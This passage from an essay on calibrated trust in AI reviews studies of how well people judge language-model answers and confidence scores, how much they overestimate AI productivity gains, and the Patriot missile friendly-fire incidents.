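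One person's assessment can also become a cue for the next person. The vendor publishes an accuracy figure, a certifier relies on it to issue a label, a manager buys the reader because of the label, and the radiologist assumes that the manager chose well. If the vendor published only the overall figure, the certifier, manager and radiologist can't tell from it how well the reader does on rare tumours.

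Schlicker and colleagues report no experiment of their own, and the model does not predict how much weight people will give each cue. The model is mainly useful for working out whether people need better training or better evidence.

### Telling a language model's right answers from its wrong ones

People who ask a language model a question often have only the wording of the answer to judge it by. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a model's answers were correct. Each person judged 40 answers, most with an explanation, but did not see the probability that the model internally assigned to its answer.

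The researchers calculated a calibration error, the average gap between people's confidence and the model's accuracy. For example, if people are 90% confident in a batch of answers and 70% are right, the gap is 20 points. If they are 60% confident in an equally large batch and 50% are right, the gap is 10 points. The calibration error across both batches is then 15 points. The researchers also measured discrimination, the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1.

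People scored about 0.6 at telling the models' correct answers from wrong ones, only slightly better than guessing, while the models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The explanations failed to convey information that the models contained. People also overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The size of that overestimate may not apply to everyday use, because the researchers chose questions across the whole range of model confidence, which probably made wrong answers unusually common.

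For 179 of the participants, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. People were more confident in an answer that began "I am sure" than in one that began "I am not sure". Longer explanations also made them more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and a statement of how sure it was.

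People's calibration and discrimination improved when the researchers counted only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal probability. But the participants' own answers did not improve, because most of them did not know enough to correct a doubtful answer. When they changed the model's answer, their new answer was right 33% of the time, while the answer they rejected was right 39% of the time. A radiologist who doubts a system's flag is better placed because she can look at the scan herself.

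The models in that study (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o) are out of date, but a more recent experiment found people no better at spotting errors. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) asked 210 people to judge an AI's moves in recordings of a puzzle where a person describes a piece and the AI has to find and place it. Participants who saw only the AI's usual messages, and not the board, accepted 78% of the wrong moves, and their discrimination score was 0.50, the same as guessing.

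Another group saw a precise description of each piece, plus an expression of doubt on moves that the researchers knew to be wrong. They accepted only 36% of the wrong moves but still accepted 74% of the right ones. However, a real system would not have this information about its own mistakes. When the researchers instead based the doubts on the AI's own uncertainty estimates, which detected errors only slightly better than chance, people deferred to the doubts but did not make better decisions. The participants had nothing at stake and might have been more careful in a live task.

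A model's expressions of doubt therefore help only if its confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models stated 88% confidence on average but were right 79% of the time, and that they lowered their confidence too little on hard questions. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), most models from June 2026 were overconfident, one by 29 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested in July, was almost exactly calibrated. Better calibration on one task may not carry over to another. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on a narrow task about the age of a text's author. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or higher when the model was wrong.

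### Showing people a confidence score

Dorsch and Deroy recommended that a tool display how confident it is in each result. If the displayed confidence is systematically too high or too low, people may still be able to learn to correct for it. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested this with 200 people and a simulated AI that estimated which colour of moving dots was more common. Participants judged 50 times whether the AI was right, with its confidence score as their only useful clue, and were told after each judgement whether they were correct.

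People who saw overconfident scores judged correctly 55% of the time in the first ten trials and 87% in the last ten, about the same as the 86% reached by the group whose scores had no such bias. When the scores were reversed, so that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong, 44% of people never learned to do much better than chance, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

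The conditions favoured learning, because feedback was immediate and the scores separated right answers from wrong ones so well that an ideal judge would have been correct 97% of the time. Radiologists often find out about missed tumours too late to learn this way, so a hospital can't count on experience to teach its staff to correct a biased score.

Whether confidence scores or explanations work better seems to depend on the task. In a study reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 people had to work out the missing part of a visual pattern. They got 37% of the puzzles right alone and 50% after seeing the AI's answer. An explanation then made them more confident but barely changed their accuracy, which was 49%. In a second study, of 100 people doing similar puzzles, adding explanations, heat maps or probabilities to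 the AI's answer made no significant difference to accuracy. The written explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model, and a current model might explain such puzzles better.

The third study used verbal logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with answers from ChatGPT-5. Its 80 participants worked in four groups of 20. The researchers chose questions so that ChatGPT-5 answered 60% of them correctly.

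| What participants saw | Kept the AI's right answers | Corrected its wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The overall figure is a weighted average of the other two. For people who saw only the answer, it is 0.6 × 62.5% + 0.4 × 27.5% = 48.5%. They would have scored 60% by copying the AI every time, so their main problem was disuse. The AI's explanations reduced both disuse and misuse, but people still failed to correct more than half of its mistakes.

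Explanations may have worked better here because readers can check a verbal argument against the question more easily than they can verify a description of a visual pattern. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) supports this idea. In that study, explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching to the AI's answer by 12%, while the AI's confidence score only weakly predicted whether people switched. Cohen and colleagues had only 20 people in each group, so the exact size of their effect is uncertain.

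### What people think they gain from AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) compared programmers' estimates of how much time AI tools saved them with the measured effect. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly chose whether to allow AI for each one. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

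*Counting the Bandages* (2026) reanalyses the data with a method suited to small samples and gives a range from 0.2% less time to 41.6% more, so AI may not have slowed the programmers down. But even a 0.2% saving is far from 20%, so the evidence that they overestimated the benefit is stronger than the evidence that AI slowed them down.

The programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which much better models have since replaced. METR (2026), the research organisation that ran the trial, began a second one in August 2025. Ten of the original programmers took 18% less time with AI and 47 new ones took 4% less, though both results are statistically compatible with no saving. METR considers the figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved, because some programmers refused to take part and others held back tasks they did not want to do without AI.

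Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR suspects that many of the answers are too high. It was able to inspect the public work of two people who claimed at least a tenfold increase in the value of their output, and it concluded that both had overstated the increase. Its own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest increases in value. METR knew of no other study that had compared beliefs with measured gains in the same people, so it is unclear how much programmers overestimate today's tools.

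Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, found a similar error on short everyday tasks, such as adding 27 and 56 or writing a thank-you message. Their three studies had 2,691 participants. People predicted that a chatbot would save them 55.7 seconds per task, but the measured saving was 7.5 seconds. On the easiest tasks, the chatbot made people ten seconds slower. Participants accurately predicted how long the tasks would take without the chatbot, but misjudged how long they would take with it.

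The chatbot, GPT-4o, is also out of date. But people spent 49 of the average 86 seconds writing or pasting their request, and a more capable model would not shorten that part much.

Using the chatbot did not correct people's expectations. In the third study, the researchers made some people use it for two tasks and others work alone. Those who had used it chose it for 44.5% of later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone, and they were less inclined to agree that easy tasks were faster without it. Li and Steyvers' participants learned because they saw the result of every judgement, whereas someone who does a sum with a chatbot doesn't see how long it would have taken to do it in her head.

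### Accurate trust and reasonable trust

These experiments compare people's trust, or the behaviour that reflects it, with how well a system performs. They do not measure whether people had good reasons for their trust. Schlicker and colleagues warn that the term "calibrated trust" can obscure this difference. In Poelitz and colleagues' experiment, for example, participants accepted 78% of the wrong moves, but they could not see the board and got only vague messages. They may have accepted those moves more because the messages told them little than because they were careless.

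The programmers' forecast was also wrong but reasonable. Earlier studies had found that AI saved programmers a lot of time, and the economics and machine learning experts whom Becker and colleagues consulted expected savings of 38% to 39%, more than the programmers did. The programmers' belief after the trial is harder to defend, since they had recorded their own times. But each had done only about 15 tasks of varying difficulty, too few to make a 19% difference obvious.

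To study whether trust is justified, researchers would have to keep the system the same and vary the evidence, the reverse of the test for warranted trust. They could give two groups of radiologists the same scan-reading system, one with a sound trial report and the other with only a brochure. If both groups trusted it equally, at least one would be responding badly to its evidence, even if that level of trust happened to match the system's performance.

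It is also unclear what people report when researchers ask them about trust. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), participants rated each of 15 predictions on how much they trusted it, how trustworthy it seemed and how accurate they thought it was. The three ratings were almost interchangeable, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.93. This matters little in a study of predictive trust, which is largely a belief about performance, but such ratings could not show whether people also thought the system was fair or respected their privacy.

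### The Patriot missile system

People have died in war because of misplaced trust. Razin and Alexander's *Developing AI Trust* (2024) describes the record of Patriot, an American air defence system that can automatically identify targets and fire on them under human supervision.

In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot reportedly succeeded against most of the Iraqi ballistic missiles it engaged. But it failed to engage one that hit a barracks in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers, and it reportedly had repeated close calls with friendly aircraft. The Army and its main contractor still praised the system. Before the 2003 Iraq War, the Army tested it with a few live intercepts of aircraft, tens of passes by real aircraft and hundreds of simulated flights. Friendly aircraft then flew tens of thousands of missions in the war, many with features the tests had not included.

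In 2003 Patriot intercepted all nine ballistic missiles it engaged. It also shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. According to Razin and Alexander, the operators had the time and means to see that these targets were not missiles and to stop the attacks. They did not do so because their training had taught them to trust the system, even when its reports were unusual. Razin and Alexander add that many other factors contributed, and that removing any one of them would have prevented the deaths.

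Patriot's successes were evidence that it could hit missiles, but the operators also trusted it to tell missiles from aircraft. Hitting every missile is no evidence that it could make this distinction, because a system that fired at everything could do the same. By Razin and Alexander's figures, two of the 11 targets it engaged in 2003 were friendly aircraft. Nine successes are also limited evidence that it hits missiles reliably, since a system that fails on 28% of missiles still has about a 5% chance of hitting nine in a row.

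The operators' trust was badly calibrated, but it may have been partly justified, since soldiers usually have good reason to believe what the Army teaches them about its equipment. The Army had less excuse, because it knew of problems with the automatic mode against aircraft, there were reports of close calls, and an unpublished report had predicted trouble. More sceptical operators might have saved the three airmen, but they would still have needed to know when to doubt the system, which they could have learned from tests with realistic air traffic.
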